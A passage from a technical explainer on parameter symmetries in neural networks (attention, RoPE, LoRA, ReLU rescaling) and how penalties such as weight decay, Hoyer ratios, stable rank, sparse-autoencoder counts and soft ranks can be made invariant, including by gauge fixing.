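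François and Ravera allow only orthogonal matrices for queries and keys, because they apply the same matrix to both. The squared norm of W_Q is invariant under orthogonal matrices, so it would pass as a regulariser if those were the only symmetries considered. But multiplying W_Q by 0.1 and W_K by 10 leaves the attention scores unchanged while reducing that squared norm to a hundredth of its value. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) argues that earlier corrections for rescaling fail in transformers because they miss most of the larger group of invertible matrices.

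Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which many current language models use, shrinks the query–key group. It divides the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score becomes q·(Tk), where T rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The matrices M and M⁻ᵀ now cancel only if Mᵀ commutes with T at every distance. If T is a quarter turn, the vectors above have the score (1, 2)·(−1, 4) = 7, but the same change of scale makes it (10, 2)·(−1, 0.4) = −9.2.

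Within one pair, the only invertible matrices that commute with such rotations are combinations of a rotation and a uniform scaling, which take two numbers to specify. A head with 128 entries therefore has 128 free dimensions for its queries and keys instead of 128² = 16,384. This count assumes that every pair turns at a different speed. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that pairs with equal speeds can also mix, which enlarges the group. RoPE does not act on values, so N can still be any invertible matrix.

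RoPE changes the penalty that weight decay induces on W_Q and W_K. Without RoPE, the infimum of the sum of their squared norms is twice the nuclear norm of their product. With RoPE, scale can move only between each rotary pair's two rows of W_Q, written Q_p, and its two rows of W_K, written K_p. The infimum is then the sum over pairs of 2‖Q_p‖‖K_p‖, so strong decay would tend to remove whole rotary pairs rather than arbitrary directions.

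Many models also use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. All heads in a group must then use the same transformation. For queries and keys with RoPE, *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts one free dimension per head entry in each group. A layer with 32 heads of 128 entries in 8 groups then has 8 × 128 = 1,024 such dimensions, compared with 32 × 128² = 524,288 without RoPE or grouping.

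### Whether the attention list is complete

It is easy to check that a transformation preserves the output, but much harder to prove that no others do. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 2025 theorem about attention without RoPE. The theorem applies if two attention layers give the same output on every sequence, all their matrices have rank d_h, and no two heads in a layer have the same query–key product. The layers then have the same number of heads, and one can be turned into the other by reordering the heads and applying an M and an N to each. Under similar assumptions, Tran and colleagues prove the corresponding result for RoPE, which has a smaller query–key group. The main step shows that heads with different scoring rules are linearly independent, so their outputs cannot cancel for all inputs.

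If either assumption fails, the network has additional symmetries. Two heads with the same query–key product attend to the same tokens, so only the sum of their value–output products matters, and part of one head's product can be moved to the other. If W_Q has rank below d_h, every query is orthogonal to some directions in the head, and the keys can change along those directions without affecting any score.

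Tran and colleagues note that the assumptions hold for almost all parameter settings. But trained weights are not a random sample of settings. Kobayashi and colleagues found that weight decay substantially lowers the rank of attention products. A trained head may therefore be close to one of the excluded cases, so that additional transformations leave its output almost unchanged.

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, find the same groups for attention, assuming full column rank and a condition they call head-wise attention controllability. They count more than 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters. Twelve layers of 12 heads, each of dimension 64, would give 144 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648, and RoPE would cut this to 599,040. In GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, transformations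 from the group preserved outputs to machine precision, while those outside it caused large errors. These tests confirm the listed symmetries but cannot rule out untested ones.

Wang and Wang also describe the symmetry group of a whole model as a product of one group per layer. For models with RMSNorm, such as LLaMA, that product leaves out the rotation of the residual stream, which changes all layers together. Tran and colleagues write that they know of no complete characterisation of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

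### Logits

Adding the same vector u to every row of the unembedding matrix shifts all logits by u·x, where x is the final hidden state. The shift cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities stay the same. The logits (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) give identical probabilities, but the squared distance between them is 300. A penalty on squared differences in logits from a reference model therefore depends on the shift, whereas a KL penalty does not. If the model shares its embedding and unembedding matrices, adding u also changes the input vectors, so the symmetry is lost.

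Adding a vector t to the key bias adds q·t to every attention score for a given query, which has no effect after the softmax. With RoPE, the added amount varies with the distance between query and key and generally does not cancel.

### Low-rank adapters

In LoRA, replacing B by BR and A by R⁻¹A leaves the product BA unchanged for every invertible matrix R. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives a small example. Let A have the rows (2, 4) and (4, 8), let B have the rows (½, ¼) and (1, ½), and let R be diagonal with entries 2 and 4. Then R⁻¹A has the rows (1, 2) and (1, 2), and BR has the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). The sum of squared entries falls from about 101.6 to 20, which is twice the nuclear norm of BA and therefore the minimum for this product. The eight stored numbers also take only two distinct values instead of six, so a penalty on the adapter's compressed size would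 fall too.

Sometimes a designer wants to control the position on the orbit. *Scale Regularization for Stable Low-Rank Adaptation* (Xeng Ian, 2026) penalises the difference between the logarithms of the two factors' magnitudes, to prevent an imbalance that can make training unstable. Multiplying B by c and dividing A by c leaves the update unchanged but shifts this difference by 2·log c, so any nonzero update can reach a difference of zero. The penalty therefore places no limit on the update itself, and preventing the imbalance does not require one.

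Freezing W₀ also removes some of the pretrained model's symmetries. Rotating the residual stream requires rotating the embedding, which is impossible if the embedding is frozen. Rescaling one SwiGLU neuron changes one row of the up-projection and one column of the down-projection, so adapters of rank r on both matrices can rescale up to r neurons if they do nothing else.

### The exact symmetries by component

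| Component | Transformation | Why the output stays the same | A measurement that moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU neuron | Incoming weights and bias × c, outgoing weights ÷ c, with c > 0 | ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) | Weight decay |
| Feed-forward layer | Reorder the hidden neurons | Same sum in another order | Distance from pretrained weights |
| SwiGLU neuron | Up-projection × c, down-projection ÷ c | (c·h)(d/c) = hd | L1 norm of hidden activations |
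| RMSNorm gain | One entry × c, matching column of every reader ÷ c | The factors cancel | Weight decay on the readers |
| Scale of the stream | Every writer × g, with g > 0 | RMSNorm(gx) = RMSNorm(x) | Size of the stream |
| Rotation of the stream | Writers GW, readers WGᵀ | (WGᵀ)(Gx) = Wx | L1 norm of the stream |
| Queries and keys | MW_Q and M⁻ᵀW_K (with RoPE, M only rotates and scales pairs) | (Mq)·(M⁻ᵀk) = q·k | Norm of W_Q |
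| Values and outputs | NW_V and W_O N⁻¹ | N⁻¹N = I | Length of value vectors |
| Logits | Add u to every unembedding row | Softmax cancels a shared constant | Squared distance between logits |
| LoRA | BR and R⁻¹A | RR⁻¹ = I | Ratio of ‖B‖ to ‖A‖ |

### Working out the symmetries for a new penalty

For a penalty on some quantity inside the network, a designer can find the relevant symmetries in four steps:

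1. Write down exactly which object the penalty measures, such as the residual stream after layer 10 or the matrix W_Q.
2. List every map that produces this object and every map that uses it, including any matrix that the model shares between two places.
3. Work out which transformations of the object the earlier maps can produce by changing trainable parameters, and which of those all the later maps can absorb.
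4. Apply some of the surviving transformations to a real model in double precision. The outputs should agree up to rounding error, and the change in the measurement shows how large the loophole is.

An L1 penalty on the hidden activations of a SwiGLU layer needs to be made invariant only to rescaling of individual activations. The down-projection, which is the only later map, can compensate for any invertible matrix applied to the activations. But the earlier maps compute each activation separately, so they can only reorder the activations and rescale each one, and reordering doesn't change the L1 norm.

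With the same L1 penalty on the residual stream, the layers that read from the stream limit the symmetries. The layers that write to it do so through linear maps, which can absorb any invertible matrix, but RMSNorm lets the reading layers compensate only for rotations and a common scale. Rotation and rescaling both change the L1 norm, so the penalty must be made invariant to both unless the embedding is frozen.

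## Ratios, counts and ranks

The simplest way to make a measurement independent of scale is to divide it by another quantity that grows in the same proportion. The vector (3, 1, 1, 1) has an L1 norm of 6 and an L2 norm (its ordinary length) of about 3.46. Doubling the vector doubles both norms, so their ratio stays at 1.73. Several common measurements work this way. In the table, s₁, s₂, … are the singular values of a matrix W in descending order, ‖W‖_F is its Frobenius norm and L is the number of layers.

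| Measurement | Formula | Unchanged by | Changed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖) | Scaling u and v by separate positive factors, rotating both together | Rotating only one |
| Hoyer ratio | ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ | Scaling the whole vector, reordering its entries | Rotation, scaling entries separately |
| Stable rank | ‖W‖_F²/s₁² | Scaling W, rotating it on either side | Other invertible matrices |
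| Effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = sᵢ/Σsⱼ | Scaling W, rotating it on either side | Other invertible matrices |
| Normalised margin | margin/‖θ‖ᴸ | Scaling all parameters together | Moving scale between layers |

The Hoyer ratio measures sparsity. It is 1 when a vector has a single nonzero entry and √n when all n entries have the same size. Stable rank and effective rank are smooth versions of the rank, and both equal 4 for a matrix with four equal singular values and no others. Multiplying a matrix by an invertible matrix can change both measures, so the result can depend on whether a designer computes them on a factor or on the product. For example, if the LoRA factor B has singular values 1 and 1, its stable rank is 2. Multiplying B by a suitable invertible matrix changes the singular values to 10 and 1 and the stable rank to 1.01. Multiplying A by the inverse keeps the product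 BA, and therefore its stable rank, the same.

A classifier's margin on an example is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the margin by cᴸ, and dividing the margin by ‖θ‖ᴸ cancels that factor. But this normalised margin still changes when a neuron is rescaled, because ‖θ‖ changes. If we take the two-weight network's output at x = 1 as the margin, the normalised margin is 6/13 for (2, 3) and 6/37 for (6, 1), although the two compute the same function. Dividing by |a||b| instead gives 1 for both.

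Designers can also remove only some of the scales. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) compares ways of scoring how well a document's vector matches a search query's vector. Cosine similarity discards the lengths of both vectors. Dividing their dot product by only the query vector's length leaves ‖d‖cos φ, where d is the document's vector and φ is the angle between the two, so the score still depends on the length of d.

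### The gradient still depends on scale

If a penalty satisfies M(cw) = M(w) for every positive c, its gradient is perpendicular to the weights and shrinks as they grow. Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives ∇M(w)·w = 0, and differentiating with respect to w gives ∇M(cw) = ∇M(w)/c. The gradient of the loss has the same two properties for weights in front of a normalisation layer. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (Arora, Li and Lyu, 2018) proves both for a loss that does not depend on the scale of some weights.

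*DeepHoyer* (Yang, Wen and Li, 2019) uses the square of the Hoyer ratio as a penalty, called Hoyer-Square. At w = (3, 1, 1, 1) its value is 36/12 = 3, and its gradient is (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The inner product of the gradient with w is −1.5 + 1.5 = 0. Doubling w to (6, 2, 2, 2) leaves the value at 3 but halves the gradient to (−0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 turns (3, 1, 1, 1) into (3.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and lowers the penalty from 3 to 1.92. The same step from (6, 2, 2, 2), where the penalty is also 3, lowers it only to 2.74. Doubling the weights cuts the decrease to about a quarter, in line with the effective learning rate of η/‖w‖². A small penalty gradient therefore doesn't show that the penalty is low, because the weights may just be large.

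The penalty's steps are perpendicular to w, so they also lengthen it, but slowly. If the gradient at length 1 has a constant size G, each step raises ‖w‖² by η²G²/‖w‖², so ‖w‖⁴ grows by about 2η²G² per step. With ηG = 0.01, ten thousand steps increase the length only from 1 to 1.32.

Moving along an orbit can make w grow much more. If w grows tenfold while the next layer shrinks to compensate, the direction of w turns 100 times more slowly under plain gradient descent, or about 10 times more slowly under Adam. The task's gradient on w shrinks by the same factor as the penalty's, so the growth does not change which functions minimise the objective. But the next layer now learns faster, and a short fine-tuning run may fit the task by changing that layer before the penalty changes w much.

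*On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) studies this slowdown in networks trained mainly to maximise cosine similarity. These networks learn from unlabelled photographs by giving two altered copies of the same photograph similar vectors, called embeddings. The gradient with respect to an embedding z has length sin φ/‖z‖, where φ is the angle between z and the other copy's embedding. If both embeddings have length ρ, one step with learning rate γ raises their cosine similarity by less than 2γ sin²φ/ρ².

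One remedy is to divide all the initial weights by a constant so that the embeddings start short. With SimSiam, a method that only pulls matching embeddings together, this raised accuracy on a 100-class image set from 62.0 to 67.2 per cent after 500 passes through the data. With SimCLR, which also pushes other embeddings apart, accuracy rose from 59.4 to 60.9 per cent. Smaller initial weights also raise the effective learning rate of any weights in front of a normalisation layer, so embedding length may not explain the whole gain.

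A more direct remedy is to multiply each embedding's gradient by ‖z‖. This raised SimCLR's accuracy on another 100-class set from 51.9 to 54.0 per cent, but training did not converge on the larger image set or with SimSiam-type methods. With this correction, the gradient's length no longer depends on ‖z‖, but a long embedding still turns more slowly than a short one. Multiplying by ‖z‖² instead would make them turn at the same rate.

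The prediction that lengths must grow holds only when the optimiser moves each vector separately. In a network, all the embeddings come from the same weights, so a step that improves one may shorten another. Draganov and colleagues found that SimSiam's embeddings could shrink even without weight decay. Unfamiliar images also had shorter embeddings, so length carried information that a cosine penalty would discard.

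Software often adds a small constant ε to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which breaks scale invariance. A vector with four entries of size c then has the Hoyer ratio 4c/(2c + ε). This is almost 2 at ordinary sizes but goes to zero as c does, so its infimum over all rescalings of the vector is zero. The slope is tiny unless c is close to ε, so the problem matters mainly if something else shrinks the weights. Arora and colleagues describe the same problem in batch normalisation and avoid it by making the added term grow with the length of the weights.

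### Lowering a ratio by raising its denominator

A ratio falls when its numerator falls or its denominator rises. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has a Hoyer ratio of 4/2 = 2. Adding a fifth entry of 100 lowers the ratio to 104/100.02, or about 1.04, close to the value of 1 for a vector with one nonzero entry. A matrix with four singular values of 1 has stable rank 4, and adding a fifth singular value of 10 lowers this to 104/100 = 1.04. In both cases the original four values are unchanged, and the exact count of nonzero values rises from 4 to 5. Effective rank gives the small singular values more weight than stable rank does, so for the same matrix it falls only from 4 to 2.7.

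A network can sometimes add such an entry without changing its outputs. Suppose the penalty is the Hoyer ratio of a ReLU layer's activations. A spare neuron with zero incoming weights and a bias of 100 has an activation of 100 on every input. If its outgoing weights are also zero, it affects only the penalty.

Gradient descent on the ratio pushes in this direction. In the worked example, the step raised the 3 and lowered the ones. Yang and colleagues derive the general rule that a step moves wⱼ towards zero if |wⱼ| is below Σwᵢ²/Σ|wᵢ| and away from zero if it is above. They present this as an advantage over L1, which shrinks large and small weights alike. But once one entry dominates, the derivatives for the others are small. At (1, 1, 1, 1, 100), the derivative for each small entry is about 0.02, compared with 0.5 at (3, 1, 1, 1).

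Sometimes a designer wants large entries to grow. *Hoyer regularizer is all you need for ultra low-latency spiking neural networks* (2022) applies Hoyer-Square to networks whose neurons either fire or stay silent, so pushing their internal values apart suits the task. *Sparse and Local Networks for Hypergraph Reasoning* (2023) applies it to gates that control which connections in a graph to keep, to push large gate values to 1 and the rest to 0. If no entry can exceed 1, the denominator is bounded. With one entry at 1, the other four have to fall to 0.01 for the ratio to reach 1.04.

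Another remedy is to treat the denominator as a constant when computing the gradient. This removes the push on large entries but leaves the gradient of an L1 penalty with coefficient λ/‖w‖₂. That gradient shrinks every entry, and part of the shrinkage only shortens the vector without changing the ratio.

In a ReLU network, the optimiser can also lower the ratio by rescaling individual neurons. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, each with incoming weights (1, 1) and outgoing weight 1. Hoyer-Square is 4 for the incoming matrix and 2 for the outgoing one. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 lowers these values to 2.04 and 1.02, about half the original total, although the function is unchanged and no weight is zero. The penalty's slope along this rescaling is zero at exact balance, but after any small imbalance, the penalty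 falls as the imbalance grows.

The Hoyer ratio does not change when all the weights are scaled by the same factor, but the network's symmetries allow a separate factor for each neuron. A designer can make the ratio invariant to these rescalings too by multiplying the length of each neuron's incoming weights by the length of its outgoing weights and taking the ratio over those products. In the example both products are √2 before and after the rescaling, so Hoyer-Square stays at 2.

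### Training on ratios

Yang and colleagues used Hoyer-Square to find unneeded weights in a network. They first trained LeNet-300-100, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, to 98.4 per cent accuracy. They then applied the penalty to every layer and trained for 250 more passes through the data. Finally, they set to zero every weight smaller in magnitude than 0.03 times its layer's standard deviation, and briefly retrained the rest without the penalty. The number of nonzero weights fell from 266,200 to about 4,600 at the same accuracy. The unsquared Hoyer ratio left about 6,000, and a modified L1 penalty about 6,400.

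On AlexNet, a much larger image classifier, the method kept 2.85 million of 60.9 million weights without increasing the error, slightly fewer than the 2.9 million kept by the best earlier method. The penalty's coefficients for the digit networks were chosen by hand, so small differences between methods may reflect tuning.

These results are better evidence of sparsity than a low ratio would be, because the pruned networks kept their accuracy. The same test would expose the two-neuron loophole above. Pruning the rescaled network at 0.03 standard deviations would delete the first neuron's outgoing weight (0.01) and the second neuron's incoming weights, which are small next to 100, so the output would be zero for every input.

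In *SR-GRPO*, Tang and Yang (2025) trained language models to raise a ratio, the stable rank, instead of lowering it. The reinforcement learning reward was the stable rank of a matrix of last-layer activations, with one row for each token in the response. For each prompt, the model in training wrote eight responses, and the method favoured those with a higher stable rank than the others. A frozen copy of the original model computed the activations, so the reward depended only on the response's text, and rotating or stretching the trained model's own activations couldn't raise it.

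Rewarding stable rank raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on four sets of mathematics problems from 28.0 to 32.4 per cent, whereas training with a learned reward model gave 27.3. More than half of the rise came from one examination, AIME, where accuracy went from 3.3 to 13.3 per cent, or three more correct answers out of 30. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the average rose from 58.5 to 64.7 per cent, but rewarding text that was predictable to the model gave 63.8, so little of that gain can be specific to stable rank.

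Stable rank and effective rank have the same invariances but can perform very differently. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs with known preferences, choosing the response with the higher stable rank was right 84.0 per cent of the time for an 8-billion-parameter model. Using effective rank instead was right 54.5 per cent of the time, only slightly better than guessing. Effective rank may still be useful for other purposes, and *Beyond the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* uses its rate of change as a training signal for reasoning models.

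### Counting active features

The L0 norm, the number of nonzero entries in a vector, is invariant to a larger group of transformations than any of these ratios. Multiplying each entry by its own nonzero factor leaves the count unchanged, so L0 closes both the sparse autoencoder's scaling loophole and the two-neuron loophole. Adding a new entry of 100 raises the count instead of lowering it.

The number of nonzero activations rises by one whether the added activation is 0.001 or 1,000. This count changes only when an activation reaches or leaves zero, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training on it therefore requires either a hard limit in place of the penalty or an artificial gradient.

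The TopK autoencoder in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) keeps the k largest feature activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, so the training loss needs no L1 penalty. The kept activations receive ordinary gradients from the reconstruction error, without the shrinkage that L1 causes.

With 32,768 features, TopK autoencoders reconstructed activations better than ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty at the same number of active features, and about as well as gated ones. The largest autoencoder had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. When its reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. Without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of features stopped activating at some point in training. The largest run reduced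 this to 7 per cent by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss that trained inactive features on the remaining error.

TopK selects the same features when all their values are scaled by the same positive factor, but scaling features separately can change the selection. Suppose k is 1 and two features have values of 5 and 4 before selection, so the layer keeps the first. Doubling the second feature's encoder weights and bias while halving its decoder column would leave a ReLU autoencoder's output unchanged. In a TopK autoencoder, the values become 5 and 8, so the layer keeps the second feature. The rescaling is no longer a symmetry because it changes the function, and the reconstruction error can penalise it.

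Fixing the number of active features does not guarantee that they are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with infinitely many features and k = 1 could assign a separate feature to each possible activation vector, and so reconstruct perfectly without finding any structure. At realistic sizes, setting k too low can also cause features to mix.

### Learned thresholds and artificial gradients

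JumpReLU autoencoders, which *Jumping Ahead* (2024) introduced, keep a count penalty but give each feature a learned threshold θ. If z is the feature's value before activation, JumpReLU returns z when z is above θ and zero otherwise. The penalty is λ times the number of features above their thresholds. Its true derivative with respect to θ is zero almost everywhere, so training uses a straight-through estimator, which computes the exact count but substitutes an artificial slope when calculating the gradient. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) writes this slope as

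−(1/ε)·K((z − θ)/ε)

where K is a bump of area 1 centred on zero and ε is its width, called the bandwidth. With a rectangular bump, the slope is −1/ε when z is within ε/2 of the threshold and zero otherwise. Averaged over many inputs, it estimates how quickly features would switch off if the threshold rose slightly.

The gradient for the threshold depends on scale because the bandwidth ε stays fixed when the features are rescaled. Suppose the threshold θ is 1, ε is 0.1 and a feature has the value 1.03. This value is within 0.05 of the threshold, so it contributes to the gradient and pushes the threshold upwards. Multiplying the encoder weights, bias and threshold by 10 and dividing the decoder column by 10 leaves the autoencoder's function and the count unchanged. But the value is now 10.3 and the threshold 10, a difference of 0.3, so this input no longer contributes to the gradient.

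If the window width ε stays fixed while everything else is multiplied by 10, about a tenth as many inputs in a large dataset fall inside the window. The average gradient is about ten times smaller, as it should be for any scale-invariant quantity, but the estimate is also noisier. Dividing by 10 instead makes the window wide compared with the threshold, so inputs far from switching contribute to the slope. Scaling ε along with θ would remove this dependence on scale.

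Researchers adjust these settings to the data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) retuned JumpReLU for its artificial data and found that an initial threshold and bandwidth of 1.0 worked well. It used an automatic controller to vary λ to reach the desired count.

In the original method, the artificial slope applies only to the thresholds, so the count penalty gives the other parameters no gradient, as *Jumping Ahead* notes. The penalty can turn off a feature by raising its threshold, but only the reconstruction error changes the encoder's directions.

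*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested how reliably training with a penalty on the number of active features reaches a chosen count. The penalty, (L0/256 − 1)², is lowest when 256 features are active. Training also adds random noise to the features before the threshold. At the two highest noise levels, the count ended at 122 and 203, because noise pushed values below their thresholds faster than the penalty could lower the thresholds. At another level, the count overshot the target by 30 per cent. TopK kept the chosen count throughout because its activation function enforces it. The autoencoder with 122 active features also reconstructed worse than one with 270, so comparing reconstruction errors alone would not have separated the effect of noise from that of sparsity.

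### Ranking and its smooth substitutes

Rank can also mean position in an order, which is unrelated to matrix rank. A developer who wants a fine-tuned model to keep the original model's ordering of several possible answers might penalise changes in each answer's rank. The scores (1, 2, 4) have ranks 1, 2 and 3. Any strictly increasing transformation, such as multiplying the scores by 10, adding 5 or cubing them, leaves these ranks unchanged.

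A rank penalty discards a lot of information because it is invariant to any change that preserves order. It has the same value for the logits (2, 1, 0) and (20, 10, 0), although the top token's probability is 0.67 for the first and 0.99995 for the second.

Ranks also have no useful gradient, because they change only when two scores cross. A common substitute replaces each comparison with a smooth one. The soft rank of score xᵢ is

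1 + the sum over j ≠ i of σ((xᵢ − xⱼ)/τ)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and the temperature τ sets how sharp the comparison is. As τ goes to zero, the soft ranks approach the exact ones. At any fixed τ, they depend on the scale of the scores.

| Scores | Soft ranks with τ = 1 |
|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.2, 0.4) | 1.90, 1.98, 2.12 |
| (1, 2, 4) | 1.32, 1.85, 2.83 |
| (10, 20, 40) | 1.00, 2.00, 3.00 |

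Every row has the same order, but a penalty on the soft ranks would differ from row to row. Training could therefore change the penalty by scaling the scores without reordering them. When the scores are far apart, as in the last row, the gradient almost vanishes, so the penalty can do little to correct a wrong order. Other methods of differentiable sorting smooth the comparison differently but usually have a similar parameter.

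Making τ proportional to the standard deviation of the scores restores invariance to scaling and to adding a constant, though not to cubing. It also turns the soft rank into a ratio, which a single large value can distort. The standard deviation of (1, 2, 4) is 1.25, and setting τ to this value gives 0.69 for the comparison of 2 with 1. Adding a score of 100 raises the standard deviation to 42.3 and lowers the comparison to 0.506, almost a tie, although the scores of 1 and 2 have not changed.

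## Gauge fixing: choosing one representative of each set of equivalent networks

Ratios, counts and ranks owe their invariance to their formulas. Gauge fixing can make any measurement invariant, including weight decay, by always taking it at the same point on each orbit. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a rule that picks one setting, the representative, from each orbit.
2. Apply the symmetry that moves the network to its representative, which leaves the function unchanged.
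3. Take the measurement there.

Equivalent networks share a representative, so a regulariser computed on the representative gives them the same score. For the two-weight network a·ReLU(bx), a designer could require both weights to have the same size. This rule maps both (a, b) = (2, 3) and (6, 1) to about (2.45, 2.45), where the sum of squares is 12. Requiring b = 1 instead maps both to (6, 1), where the sum is 37.

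The choice of rule also changes the penalty's effect. For a positive slope s, weight decay equals 2s, the orbit infimum, under the balance rule and s² + 1 under the rule b = 1, so it can push the slope all the way to zero only under the balance rule. However, the balance rule selects no representative for (0, 3), because the orbit contains only pairs (0, b) with positive b.

### Constraints and rebalancing

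A hard constraint keeps the network at its representative throughout training, as with the unit-length decoder columns of a sparse autoencoder. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) gives a similar rule for whole ReLU networks, which rescales each hidden neuron so that its incoming weights and bias together have length 1, unless they are all zero. One pass from input to output is enough, because rescaling a neuron doesn't change the neurons before it. The paper uses this rule to simplify a proof, but a developer could enforce it during training.

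Periodic rebalancing lets the optimiser update the weights without constraint, then rescales the network to its representative. *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks* (2019) balances the weight norms of a ReLU network without changing its function. Its procedure resembles the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of a matrix. Networks that compute the same function but are not rescalings of each other can still have different representatives, and so different scores.

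*Balanced LoRA* (Castin, Nadjahi and colleagues, 2026) rebalances low-rank adapters after every optimiser step to speed up training. It replaces B and A with the balanced factors from the singular value decomposition of BA, which have the smallest weight-decay penalty of any factors with the same product. Near a minimum, gradient descent slows down when the condition number is high, meaning that the loss curves much more steeply in some directions than in others. When the adapter can match a target matrix exactly, balanced factors have the lowest possible condition number, which is 8 for a target with singular values 4 and 1. Multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 leaves BA unchanged but raises the condition number to about 40,000.

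The gains on real models were modest. With rank-8 adapters on Qwen-2.5-3B, the test loss on the Alpaca instruction dataset was 1.350, against 1.352 for ordinary LoRA. With rank 128 on mathematics problems, the final training loss was 1.014, against 1.030. Castin and colleagues chose each method's learning rate at rank 8, so some of the difference at rank 128 may be due to tuning.

### A soft penalty on imbalance

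A soft penalty adds a term to the objective that is lowest at the representative. Terin tested one on ReLU networks. For a hidden neuron with incoming weights of length n₁ and outgoing weights of length n₂, let

u = log n₁ + log n₂ and v = log n₁ − log n₂

Multiplying the incoming weights by s and dividing the outgoing weights by s leaves u unchanged and adds 2·log s to v, so v gives the neuron's position on its orbit. The penalty is λ times the average of v² over the hidden neurons. A small constant inside the logarithms keeps them finite if a length reaches zero. For (6, 1), n₁ is 1 and n₂ is 6, so u = 1.79 and v = −1.79. Choosing s = √(n₂/n₁) = 2.45 gives the balanced representative, where v = 0.

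If every neuron has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights, rescaling can bring this penalty to zero. Its orbit infimum is therefore zero, so it does not lastingly bias training towards one function over another. Terin intends it only to make training more stable.

The penalty can still change the function while reducing the imbalance. At (6, 1), gradient descent on v² moves (a, b) in the direction (−1, 6), but the orbit runs in the direction (−6, 1). A step to (5.99, 1.06) reduces the imbalance but also raises the slope from 6 to 6.35, and training on the task loss then has to bring it back down. Terin's equations imply that the penalty increases u whenever a neuron is out of balance, though the effect is small near balance. Rebalancing leaves the function unchanged because it moves exactly along the orbit.

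Terin trained a network with one input and 20 hidden units to fit a noisy, wavy curve. Training inputs ranged from −2 to 2, and validation inputs from −3 to 3. The table gives mean squared errors, with standard deviations across random seeds.

| λ | Training error | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5358 ± 0.0017 | 0.5169 ± 0.0038 |
| 0.05 | 0.5312 ± 0.0025 | 0.5156 ± 0.0044 |
| 0.1 | 0.5281 ± 0.0055 | 0.5218 ± 0.0128 |
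| 0.2 | 0.5240 ± 0.0083 | 0.5418 ± 0.0413 |
| 0.5 | 0.5177 ± 0.0081 | 0.63 ± 0.16 |

The improvement at λ = 0.05 is only 0.0013, about a third of the standard deviation, so it may well be due to chance. At λ = 0.5 the validation error is clearly higher on average but varies a lot between seeds. The training error fell as λ rose, so the stronger penalty did not stop the network from fitting the training data.

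A network that always output zero would have a validation error of about 0.51 on noise-free data. Unless noise accounts for most of the errors in the table, these networks learned very little of the curve.

Terin also compared training with and without the penalty at three learning rates. At the highest rate, training was unstable without the penalty and stable with λ = 0.2. But the unstable runs had a validation error of 0.521, lower than that of the penalised runs at any learning rate (0.525 to 0.568). The experiment can show that a penalty with an infimum of zero still affects a training run of limited length, but it is too small to show whether gauge fixing would help a large network. Terin does not claim large gains in accuracy.

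### Balancing low-rank adapters

Xeng Ian's penalty for LoRA applies the same idea to whole matrices. If Ā and B̄ are the mean squared entries of A and B, the penalty is

(log Ā − log(B̄ + ε))²

where ε is a small constant. The paper argues that when the two means are about equal, some learning rate lets both factors learn at a speed that does not depend on the network's width. It has no experimental results, only a plan to compare the method with other versions of LoRA on models of various sizes, such as 7 to 70 billion parameters.

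The penalty could cause problems at the start of training, because LoRA normally initialises B to zero. The penalty's gradient with respect to B is zero there, so at the first step the penalty can reduce the imbalance only by shrinking A.

Ordinary weight decay may make a balancing penalty unnecessary. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) proves that it balances the factors wherever training comes to rest. Write G for the gradient of the task loss with respect to BA. At a point where the whole objective has zero gradient,

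GAᵀ + λB = 0 and BᵀG + λA = 0

If we multiply the left equation by Bᵀ from the left and the right equation by Aᵀ from the right, both have the same first term, BᵀGAᵀ. The second terms must then be equal, so BᵀB = AAᵀ. A penalty on the difference between BᵀB and AAᵀ is zero at such a point, so it can only affect the path training takes to that point.

Factors can also stay nearly balanced without a balancing penalty. *PoLoRA* (2026), which introduces an optimiser for LoRA, tracked the ratio of the largest singular value of B to that of A while fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on mathematics. The ratio started at zero and settled near 1 at every adapter rank tested. The result may not carry over to Adam.

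A rank-8 adapter has 8 × 8 = 64 dimensions of symmetry, and these rules fix different numbers of them. Xeng Ian's penalty controls only one, the overall ratio of the two factors. The condition BᵀB = AAᵀ fixes 36, and the other 28 are rotations. If the singular values are all different and nonzero, the singular value decomposition used by Castin and colleagues also fixes the rotations, leaving only sign flips.

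### The rule is itself a choice

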